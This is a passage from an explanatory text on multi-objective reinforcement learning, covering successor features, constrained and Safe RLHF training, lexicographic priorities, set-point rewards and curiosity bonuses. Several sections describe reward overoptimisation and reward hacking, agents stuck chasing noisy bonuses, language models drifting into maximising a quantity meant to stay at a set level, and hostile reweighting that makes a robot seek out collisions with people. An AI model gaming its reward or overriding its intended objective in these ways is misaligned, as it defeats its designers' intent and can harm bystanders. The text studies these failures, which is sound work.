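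Reward Bases has the same limitation, because its values also depend on the policy the agent followed while learning. In the 36-square test, both Reward Bases and the successor representation needed some retraining whenever a different object became valuable. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to limited experience, but estimates that still reflect the agent's old behaviour could have the same effect. The salt experiment could not reveal the problem, because the salt arrived in the rat's mouth whatever the rat did.

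### Choosing among stored policies

Barreto and colleagues' solution is to store successor features for several policies. When the weights change, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. They call this *generalised policy improvement*:

chosen action = the a with the largest ψᵢ(s, a)·w for any stored policy i

The next table applies it to the hungry agent.

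| Stored policy | Left door | Right door | Left score when hungry | Right score when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Seek food | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Seek water | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |

The best score for the left door is now 1, so the agent goes left. It repeats the comparison inside the room and takes the food. If it becomes thirsty, the water-seeking policy scores the left door 1 and the right door 0, so the agent goes left again.

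Barreto and colleagues proved that, from every starting point, the resulting behaviour is at least as good under the new weights as the best stored policy. It can be better than all of them, since the agent may follow different policies in different places. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the agent could do worse than the best stored policy, but by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 2.

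The guarantee is relative to the agent's stored policies, not to the best possible behaviour. Suppose the left room also contains a watermelon worth (0.8, 0.8), and the right door now leads to soup worth (0.6, 0.6). An agent that weights hunger and thirst at 0.5 each should go left for the watermelon, which scores 0.8. But if its only stored policies are to seek food and to seek water, the left door scores 0.5 under each. The soup scores 0.6, so the agent goes right.

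Storing a third policy, for equal weights, fixes this. If the weight on food is w and the weight on water is 1 − w, the watermelon is best whenever w is between 0.2 and 0.8. Food is best above that range, and water is best below it, so three policies are enough for every mixture of hunger and thirst. In 2022 Lucas Alegre, Ana Bazzan and Bruno da Silva showed that building a collection with a best policy for every weighting is the same problem as multi-objective learning with weighted sums. Their algorithm repeatedly trains on the weights where a new policy could help most, until the collection is complete. Weighted sums still can't get the lunch robot to divide its time between two buildings, however many policies it stores.

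### Evidence from people

People seem to use something like a successor representation, though not on its own. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues taught people that one starting point led through a chain of states to a large reward and another led to a small one. They then changed either the rewards at the ends of the chains or the connections between the states, without showing the starting points again. A stored successor representation can adapt to new rewards immediately, but it becomes outdated when the connections change. People were better at revising their choice of starting point after the rewards changed than after the connections changed. They still adjusted somewhat to the new connections, which suggests that they combined stored predictions with some planning.

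In 2021, Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman tested whether people reuse whole policies. Participants made two choices in a row to reach outcomes with several features, and the value of those features changed from task to task. Those who learned the tasks behaved as if they applied earlier policies to new tasks, as generalised policy improvement does. A brain-imaging study of 38 people by Sam Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour, and activity patterns in visual and prefrontal areas carried information about the earlier solutions that the algorithm would reuse. These tasks used points and pictures, so they are evidence about how people pursue new goals, not about how hunger or thirst works.

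### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, a person chooses the features. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, a system first learns from experience without any task reward, often discovering its own features. Someone then supplies a reward, and the system produces a policy for it without further training. One common method, the forward–backward representation, learns a large family of policies and a summary of which states each will reach. To specify a task, an engineer scores a sample of recorded states, and the system converts the scores into a short list of numbers that selects a policy.

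In 2025 Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues used this approach in Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. They trained it on unlabelled recordings of human movement as well as its own experience. It could then imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a new reward, and its results were competitive with those of systems trained for each task. Later that year, the BFM-Zero project applied a similar method to a physical humanoid robot. But the first policy such a system produces is often not its best. Harshit Sikchi and colleagues (2025) searched among the policies such systems had already learned and improved performance by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of attempts.

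Friedman and Fontaine's agent could also follow new weights, but only on the penalties it had trained with, whereas these systems accept rewards that nobody specified during training.

### What reweighting cannot reach

No choice of weights can express a distinction that the features leave out. If an agent's only features are food and water, fresh meat and rotten meat of the same size look identical to it, so any weights that make it want one make it want the other. Barreto and colleagues point out that features can express any reward exactly if the reward itself is one of them, but the designer would then have to know the reward in advance. Discovering features automatically reduces this problem, but a limited set of features will still miss some distinctions.

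Reweighting also requires the world to stay the same. If someone moves the food from the left room to the right, the weights are still correct, but every successor feature for those doors is wrong.

Finally, the system needs a way to set the weights. Animals inherit circuits that measure salt, water and energy, and can calculate at least some weights from a shortage. A delivery robot has no comparable way to work out how many late parcels are as bad as frightening one pedestrian. The weights can be fitted to examples, but someone still has to score the examples.

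### Correction and misuse

Suppose a delivery robot has learned separate estimates of parcels delivered and bumps into people for two routes. It expects 10 parcels and one bump a day in a busy corridor, and 8 parcels and no bumps in a quiet one. With a weight of 1 for each parcel and −1 for each bump, the busy route scores 9 and the quiet one 8. If the engineers change the weight for bumps to −5, the scores become 5 and 8, and the robot switches routes at once. A robot that had learned only total values would have to bump into more people before it switched routes.

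Reweighting can't correct a faulty measurement, however. If the robot's bump sensor misses children, a larger penalty makes it more careful only around adults.

Changing the weight in the other direction is just as easy. With a weight of +5 for each bump, the busy route scores 15, and the robot chooses it because it will hit someone there. A system that predicts harm well enough to avoid it therefore already has much of the knowledge it would need to cause it. The rats used the same prediction of salt first to avoid the lever and then to approach it.

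The damage a hostile change to the weights could do depends on which policies the system has stored. Chasing people might produce 20 bumps and no deliveries, which would score 100 under the new weight. A robot trained only with penalties for bumps probably has no policy for chasing people, so it would take the busy corridor instead. But a robot that has a best policy for every weighting, including positive weights on bumps, would have one. Engineers can therefore limit misuse by training only for the range of weights they would accept and rejecting any others, though this makes the system less flexible if they later need a weight outside that range.

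When experimenters artificially activated AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten as much as they wanted, the share of food trials the mice completed correctly rose from 22 to 65 per cent in a test of five animals. Their dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the food tone than those of mice that had gone without food overnight. The value system used the weights the experimenters had set, even though they didn't match the body's needs. An AI system built this way would also use whatever weights it was given, so its engineers would have to control who can change them and record every change.

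## Constraints, strict priorities and objectives that can be satisfied

If a delivery robot's reward is +1 for each parcel and −5 for each bump, it will accept another bump whenever that lets it deliver more than five extra parcels. A heavier penalty raises the number of parcels needed but doesn't rule out the trade. Engineers have tried three ways to stop gains on one objective from outweighing losses on another. They can limit the harm, rank safety strictly above deliveries, or make each extra parcel worth less than the one before.

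### A limit and its price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity under a limit. Its usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which has one reward function to maximise and others that restrict which policies the agent may use. Csaba Szepesvári suggests in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives.

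Suppose the robot has two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per trip and causes 0.3 bumps on average. The slow one earns 6 and causes 0.05. The engineers set a limit of 0.1 bumps per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, then:

average cost = 0.3p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.25p

This stays within the limit if p is at most 0.2. The best policy is therefore to take the fast route on a random 20 per cent of trips, which gives an average reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

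A learner can find this policy by the *Lagrangian* method, which replaces the limit with a price λ (lambda) on each unit of cost:

score = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The robot learns to maximise the score, while a separate rule raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. The limit adds the same amount to both routes' scores, so we can leave it out when comparing them. When λ is 10, the fast route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the slow one scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. When λ is 20, the fast route scores 4 and the slow one scores 5. Both score 5.2 when λ is 16.

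A limit on expected cost therefore does not rule out dangerous actions. The robot still takes the dangerous route on one trip in five, and on those trips it is as likely to hit someone as a robot with no limit.

But the limit does prevent a higher delivery reward from causing more bumps. Suppose the reward for the fast route rises from 10 to 14. A robot with a fixed penalty of 16 per bump now scores the fast route at 9.2 and the slow one at 5.2, so it always takes the fast route and causes three times as many bumps as the engineers allowed. Under the constraint, the penalty rises to 32 per bump, and the robot still takes the fast route on only 20 per cent of trips.

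### Is a constraint only a penalty?

The Lagrangian score is itself one number, so a defender of the single reward number could argue that a constraint is just a penalty under another name. This is partly true, because with the right penalty weight, the best possible score equals the best reward the constraint allows. In the example, both are 5.2 plus the 16 × 0.1 left out earlier, or 6.8.

With a penalty of 16, both routes score the same, so going fast on every trip scores as well as going fast on one in five. Below 16, the robot should always go fast, and above 16 it should always go slow. No fixed penalty makes a mix of fast and slow trips better than the alternatives.

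*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two constraints. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and otherwise as much time as possible in a hallway between them. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back. Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose each step in the hallway earns a reward of 1 and each step in a room earns a fixed reward for that room. If both room rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway, which leaves too little for the rooms. If either is above 1, it settles in the room with the higher reward and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including one that never visits the second room.

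Their solution is to keep adjusting the cost multiplier while the agent works. Suppose that after each trip the delivery robot's multiplier changes by 20 × (cost − limit), where cost is the average for the route it took. A fast trip then raises the multiplier by 4 and a slow trip lowers it by 1.

| Trip | Price before the trip | Better route at that price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | Fast | +4 |
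| 2 | 19.5 | Slow | −1 |
| 3 | 18.5 | Slow | −1 |
| 4 | 17.5 | Slow | −1 |
| 5 | 16.5 | Slow | −1 |
| 6 | 15.5 | Fast | +4 |

The robot goes fast on one trip in five, as it should. The penalty weight tracks how far the robot has exceeded its limit so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, this procedure keeps the long-run average within every limit and earns close to the best possible reward. In a simulation, they trained an agent to act well at any penalty weight, then had it divide its time between four regions with minimum shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. All 100 runs met all four requirements.

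The Lagrange multiplier never settles, however, so an engineer can't stop the process at an arbitrary moment and use the robot's current policy, which might be "always go fast". Ordinary Lagrangian training has the same problem and also reacts more slowly, because the learner has to relearn its policy each time the multiplier crosses the tipping point, and it can exceed the limit further in the meantime.

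This result partly supports the defender. If the robot can observe its current price, each step again has a single reward that depends only on the state and action, as it did when the lunch robot kept a tally. Without that memory, this objection fails. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward for states and actions can express a broad class of goals that includes constrained ones.

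For language models, the objection is harder to dismiss. Training usually penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour, which keeps its choices partly random. Suppose the robot began by choosing its routes equally often, and a similar penalty with a strength of 1 discourages it from drifting. A second penalty with a fixed weight of about 21.5 then makes it go fast on 20 per cent of trips. A single fixed weight can therefore produce the right mixture, but someone has to find it, and find it again whenever the rewards change.

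Engineers can also turn a constraint into an ordinary penalty by accident. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a constraint meant to make a model's reasoning more concise, then fixes the multiplier λ in advance. Once λ is fixed, the limit only adds a constant to the score, so changing the limit has no effect on which policy is best.

### Safe RLHF

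Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model built from human judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a constraint to this method. Crowdworkers compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harmlessness judgements and safety labels. The cost model was meant to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

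Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues could not guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine responses score −1 and a tenth scores +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth response is very harmful. The designer can require a lower average, but very safe responses can still offset a dangerous one.

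The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's test responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These gains do not all come from the constraint, because each round also used new human judgements, and before the later rounds researchers attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly.

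A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint itself. The lowest and highest penalties each sacrificed one objective to the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a penalty that changed during training. This is moderate evidence for the changing penalty, because GPT-4 judged the results and the team tested no fixed penalty between 2 and 5, where a better one might lie.

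Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they were asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, but only 62 per cent when giving one overall preference. An engineer who collected the judgements separately would keep this benefit even after adding the two scores together.

### Stopping before a measure goes wrong

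Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints for a different purpose, to stop training from pushing reward scores too high. A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, so as training raises its score, real quality usually rises at first and then falls. They call the score at which quality peaks the *proxy point*, and they tried to make each reward reach that point and go no further.

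The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as a stand-in for true quality. They located the proxy points by pushing the rewards too far in trial runs and checking where this average peaked. The best stopping points for both rewards together differed from those for each reward alone, and they worked better.

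In the most successful version, the model's main objective was to stay close to its original behaviour, subject to both rewards hitting their proxy points. Because the rewards had to match these targets exactly, the multipliers could become negative and push a reward back down if it overshot. This version beat the usual weighted sum and held up better when training ran three times as long. However, it needed accurate targets. When they were 10 per cent too low, the model improved quickly but levelled off early, and when they were 10 per cent too high, it kept increasing the rewards past the point where they were useful.

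The method therefore can't find the proxy points without some measure of true quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model, and again found the stopping point by checking against a trusted "gold" model.

### Newer constraints on language models

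Most later work tries to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that it does so with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the penalty weight that changes during training with a fixed one. In principle, a fixed penalty can enforce a limit exactly if it applies only to the *excess* over the limit. In the delivery example, any penalty above 16 per unit of excess average cost makes 20 per cent fast trips the single best choice, because going below the limit brings no benefit and going above it adds more penalty than reward.

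*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem of a penalty weight on a constraint that never settles. It presents a training method in which the final policy, not just the average of all the policies along the way, approaches the solution. Developers need this because they normally release the last model.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which should make it harder to hide a few terrible responses behind many harmless ones. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model is writing. An engineer could then change the trade-off without retraining, but so could anyone else who controls how the model runs.

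All these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, so they don't cover a dangerous answer that the cost model scores too low.

### A price that falls after good luck

The changing penalty weight resembles the fading caution of mice that faced the roaring monster. In both cases, experience without harm makes the learner more willing to take risks, which is dangerous when disasters are rare. If the weight is adjusted only in response to accidents, it keeps falling while a robot has none, so a run of good luck weakens the constraint. Engineers can reduce this problem by estimating the risk from near misses or simulations, or by setting a minimum weight.

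The analogy fails when a mouse first encounters a new object. In the procedure that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe, the weight on each requirement starts at zero, so a requirement doesn't affect the agent's behavior until the agent has fallen short of it. Mice approached a new object cautiously before anything bad had happened. Engineers could copy this by starting with a high weight. A constraint also needs a fixed number for the average amount of danger, and there is no evidence that a mouse aims for one.

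### Strict priorities

A *lexicographic priority* ranks objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If the robot's designer ranks safety first, deliveries matter only when choosing between equally safe policies.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, turns this into a procedure:

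1. Start with all possible policies.
2. Keep those whose expected return on the first objective is within a chosen slack, ε, of the best available.
3. From those, keep the policies within a chosen slack of the best on the second objective, and continue down the list.

With ε = 0, the priority is strict. Some of the paper's algorithms learn separate action values for each objective, discard actions that fall short on the first objective, and use the second to choose among the rest. Others train the policy directly, using Lagrange multipliers to hold higher-priority objectives at their best level while improving lower-priority ones.

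Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its garage, which earns nothing and bumps nobody. Under a strict priority for safety it will never leave, because every route risks a bump. With a slack of 0.05, it can take the slow route. With a slack of 0.1, it can go fast on 20 per cent of trips, as it did under the constraint. A priority with slack is therefore a constraint whose limit depends on the safest option available. If the robot can no longer stay in the garage, the safest option is the slow route, at 0.05 bumps. A slack of 0.1 then permits 0.15 bumps, and the robot goes fast on 40 per cent of trips.

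Even without a garage, exact ties are rare. A third route might earn only 2 and cause an estimated 0.049 bumps per trip. A strictly safe robot would prefer it to the slow route, giving up a reward of 4 on every trip to avoid one bump in 1,000 trips. If the difference is only an error in the estimates, the robot gives up that reward without becoming any safer. Noise in the top objective can therefore prevent all the lower objectives from affecting the choice. A slack larger than the noise fixes this, but slack can accumulate over several decisions. If the robot applies a slack of 0.01 separately at each of 20 junctions, it could cause 0.2 more bumps than necessary.

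Designers often use a threshold instead, so that all policies with, say, 0.1 bumps or fewer count as equally safe. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few earlier methods of this kind were rules of thumb without guarantees and could leave an agent unable to reach its goal. The consistency condition behind temporal-difference learning doesn't apply to such objectives, for the same reason it failed for the spaceship with a target success rate. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes for the older methods and a new method that adjusts the policy directly.

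If no policy can reach the threshold, the robot works on the top objective forever and deliveries never count. Constraints have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent was given an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. The constraint's multiplier kept growing, the policy updates became larger and larger, and the agent's performance collapsed completely. To prevent this, the paper normalises the multipliers so that no constraint can make the updates arbitrarily large.

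A milder kind of priority gives credit for a secondary reward only when the primary one is met. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this approach kept working in tests where a Lagrangian method based on the work of Moskovitz and colleagues collapsed.

A strict priority for safety describes the behavior of mice fairly well in their first session with the monster, but it can't explain why the same mice later drank in front of the monster, or why hunger makes mice seek food despite a threat.

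### Objectives that can be satisfied

An animal can satisfy both hunger and thirst without ranking one above the other, because eating makes it less hungry. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a theory of reward on this idea. Each bodily quantity, such as energy or water, has a *set point*. The animal's *drive* measures how far it is from all its set points, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive. In a simple version, the drive is the sum of the squared distances from the set points.

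Suppose a rat is 2 units below its set point for food and 8 below its set point for water. Its drive, the sum of the squared distances from the set points, is 4 + 64 = 68. One unit of food lowers the drive to 1 + 64 = 65, a reward of 3, while one unit of water lowers it to 4 + 49 = 53, a reward of 15, so the rat should drink first. Once it has reached both set points, another unit of food raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward for overeating is −1.

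The rat can't increase its total reward by making itself hungry so that it can enjoy eating. Moving 3 units away from a set point gives a reward of −9, and moving back one step later gives +9, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 8.1. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points.

An objective can also have *diminishing returns* without ever being fully satisfied. For example, the lunch robot could add the square roots of the two buildings' totals instead of the totals themselves. The first lunch in a building is then worth 1, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.16. Policy D, which is new in the table, has the same total as C but is less balanced.

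| Policy | Lunches for north and south | Total lunches | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| B | 0 and 10 | 10 | 3.16 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
| D | 7 and 1 | 8 | 3.65 |

The robot now prefers C, which it could not do under any weighted sum of lunches. A utility with diminishing returns is called *concave*, after the shape of its graph. It favours balance because an equal improvement always adds the most utility when it goes to the objective that is furthest behind.

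### Soft maximin

In 2018 Peter Vamplew and four co-authors argued that most proposals for keeping AI beneficial involve weighing several factors, and that maximising one expected utility handles this badly. They recommended keeping a vector of utilities and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. One such rule is *maximin*, which judges each option by its worst score. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) trains language models with a version in which each response passes or fails on format, length and diversity, and its reward is the lowest of the three marks. Diversity therefore can't make up for a broken format. But a response that fails one check gets the same reward as one that fails all three, so a model that always fails at least one receives no signal that it is close to passing.

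Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas designed softer versions, in which low scores count for most but not for everything. Their most successful function treats gains and losses differently:

value of a gain x = ln(x + 1)

value of a loss x = 1 − eˣ

A loss of 2 on safety is worth −6.39, and it takes a gain of about 594 on deliveries to make up for it. A loss of 3 would take a gain of more than 190 million, so for serious harms the function works like a veto, though it isn't formally one. Small harms are much easier to offset. A gain of 0.11 makes up for a loss of 0.1, so if the robot applies the function separately to each trip, small gains could outweigh a little harm on each of a thousand trips. On four small test problems, agents using the function learned faster than agents using an earlier thresholded method on three and did equally well in the end.

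Engineers also build targets into training. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets a robot's task reward to zero and expresses everything it should do as constraints, with multipliers that adjust automatically. Once the robot meets all the constraints, it has nothing to maximise. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact language model to evaluate answers, gives each reward a target and a weight that grows with the reward's distance from that target. As easy rewards such as correct formatting approach their targets, training shifts to harder ones. These adaptive weights did better than fixed ones, which supports using targets to make learning efficient. However, the finished model doesn't necessarily treat its goals as satisfied at those levels.

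An agent doesn't always stop when it reaches its target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. An agent that maximises the *probability* of reaching its target can keep trying to raise that probability, so the designer has to let it stop when it is sure enough. In tests by Pihlakas and colleagues, some language models drifted into maximising a quantity they were supposed to keep at a set level.

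Set points explain one part of animal behaviour under threat better than a fixed limit or a strict ranking does. If approaching a predator carries a penalty of 5, a rat that is 2 units short of water should stay away, because a drink is worth only 3. When the rat is 8 units short, the drink is worth 15 and it should approach. Its estimate of the danger hasn't changed, and it would be no bolder where there was nothing to drink. Experimenters found something close to this in hungry mice. Set points alone don't explain why mice grew bolder from one monster session to the next. For that to happen, the threat estimate or its influence on the mouse has to change.

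To keep a delivery robot from behaving like the thirsty rat, its engineers could make each additional parcel earn less reward than the last and set a separate limit on how often the robot bumps into people. A backlog would then affect which parcels the robot carried first, but not how many bumps were allowed.

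## Curiosity bonuses added to a task reward

A delivery robot that earns a reward only at the loading bay has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the bay. In a large building, random turns may never take it there. Engineers often respond by adding a second reward for exploring, a *curiosity bonus*:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β (beta) sets how much the bonus counts. Engineers add the bonus to help the robot find the bay, but the bonus is part of the reward, so the robot may also learn to give up parcels for it.

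### What earns a bonus

A *novelty bonus* rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, a common choice is:

novelty bonus = 1 / √n(s)

A *prediction-error bonus* rewards outcomes that the agent failed to predict:

prediction-error bonus = (outcome − predicted outcome)²

An *information-gain bonus* rewards observations that change the agent's beliefs. If p is the probability the agent gave each possibility before the observation, and q is the probability it gives afterwards:

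information-gain bonus = the sum over all possibilities of q × log₂(q / p)

Suppose an agent can open a door or press a button. The room behind the door is either always lit or always dark, and the agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. Each press of the button lights a lamp with probability 0.5, which the agent's model already includes. If light counts as 1 and darkness as 0, the agent's best first prediction is 0.5 for either action.

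| Bonus | Door, first time | Door, 100th time | Button, first time | Button, 100th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Information gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain counts are little use in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. One substitute is the *pseudo-count*, which is calculated from how much a model's estimate of a screen's probability rises after the model trains on that screen once more. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula. If the estimate doubles, the pseudo-count is about 1, and if it rises by only 1 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 100.

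### The noisy television

The button in the table gives a prediction-error bonus forever. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, pressing it on every step is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5. A task reward of 10 that arrives on the twentieth step is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1.35, so the agent should keep pressing the button even if it knows where the task reward is. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

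Information gain avoids the trap, but Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) considered such measures too computationally demanding to use at scale. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, they use two neural networks instead. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the same screen, and its squared error is the bonus. The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network predicts them better for screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same screen, the second never has to predict a random outcome.

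The team tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and dodges deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. For comparison, they trained an agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the *next* screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't tell which room it would be in next. This agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus, 8,152 for one with random network distillation, and 4,753 for humans.

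Random network distillation can still be distracted. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. At the start of each episode, dots appeared at random places in the corridor. Although the method has a fixed answer for every picture, the new arrangements kept earning bonuses, and the agent did worse than one with no bonus.

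### Two value heads

Burda and colleagues gave their agent separate value heads for the task reward and the bonus, because the two returns should end at different times. The task return stops at "game over". If the bonus return also stopped there, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards a secret room, since dying would end its chance to earn bonuses for further discoveries, so they let the bonus return continue into the next game. They couldn't do the same for the task reward, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

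The agent explored more rooms when the bonus return continued past "game over", though its score was similar. Having a separate head for each return also allowed different discount factors, and scores improved when the team raised the task's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 and left the bonus's at 0.99. But when both returns stopped at "game over", two heads did slightly worse than one. Separate estimates therefore helped by letting the agent look ahead differently for each reward, and there was no sign that separation was useful in itself.

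Once the agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations kept earning bonuses because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

### One game out of sixty

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the success on Montezuma's Revenge carried over to other games. They paired each of several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and gave each agent 200 million frames of play. The baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which an agent occasionally takes a random action.

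On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation and two kinds of pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the baseline. Random network distillation did no better than the pseudo-counts, though it is newer. On six other games with rare rewards, the baseline did about as well as any bonus, and on Gravitar it did clearly better. Across 60 games, bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. Neither tuning the bonuses on easier games nor training for a billion frames on the hard ones made much difference.

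In the earlier version of their study, Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the random-network bonus without other techniques that had been critical to its original score. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against adding a bonus to every task than against Burda's complete system. The results also show that relying on a single game can be misleading, since researchers had been tuning their methods on Montezuma's Revenge.

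### Too much, too little, or in the wrong place

One difficulty is choosing the weight β. In the map with the dots, a learner can earn bonuses in the corridor without reaching the goal, so a high weight distracts it. With a low weight, it may explore too little. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in a selection of Atari games and found none that consistently helped.

A bonus can also run out before the robot has explored enough. After 10,000 visits, a count-based bonus falls to 0.01. If the loading bay is behind a door that opens only after a long sequence of actions, the robot may use up the bonus for the whole corridor before finding the sequence. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the random-network bonus also disappears over time, as the second network learns to imitate the first. The robot may then earn almost no bonus for entering unvisited rooms that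 resemble familiar ones.

An agent may forget how to get back to places that still offer a strong bonus. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this *detachment* and gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores part of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. By then the agent has probably forgotten how to reach the unexplored part of the west maze, and the route there earns little bonus because the agent has taken it before.

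The remedy is to record promising places, return to one and only then explore. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested this method, called Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore*, using a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore used a fiftieth as many frames and found ways to reach all four shelves, and policies trained on its discoveries succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. But it returned to each place by resetting the simulator, which isn't possible with a real robot. The team also developed a version in which a learned policy returns to each place.

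Finally, a bonus that never fades can change which policy is best, making exploration a terminal objective instead of an auxiliary signal. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver 10 parcels a day by the main corridor or 9 through a lobby where the crowd is always different. If the lobby earns a novelty bonus of 2 a day, that route scores 11 and the robot takes it every day. It keeps delivering one fewer parcel a day long after it has learned everything useful about the building.

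### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its extra rewards cancel out over an episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to curiosity bonuses. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method in effect subtracts the accumulated bonus on the last step of the episode. Without discounting, the lobby route would score 11 − 2 = 9, and the main corridor would again have the higher score.

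In two small grid tasks, the method kept agents from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only tasks that end. Like other potential-based shaping, the method guarantees only that the bonus won't change which policy is best, so the bonus can still distract an agent while it is learning.

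The simplest remedy is *annealing*, which lowers β on a fixed schedule until the task reward dominates. Annealing worked better than a constant weight in the Atari experiments by Chen and colleagues. However, the engineer has to guess when exploration should end, and the right moment differs between games. In Carnival, the agent's score jumped near the end of training, just as the researchers' adaptive method was increasing the bonus's influence.

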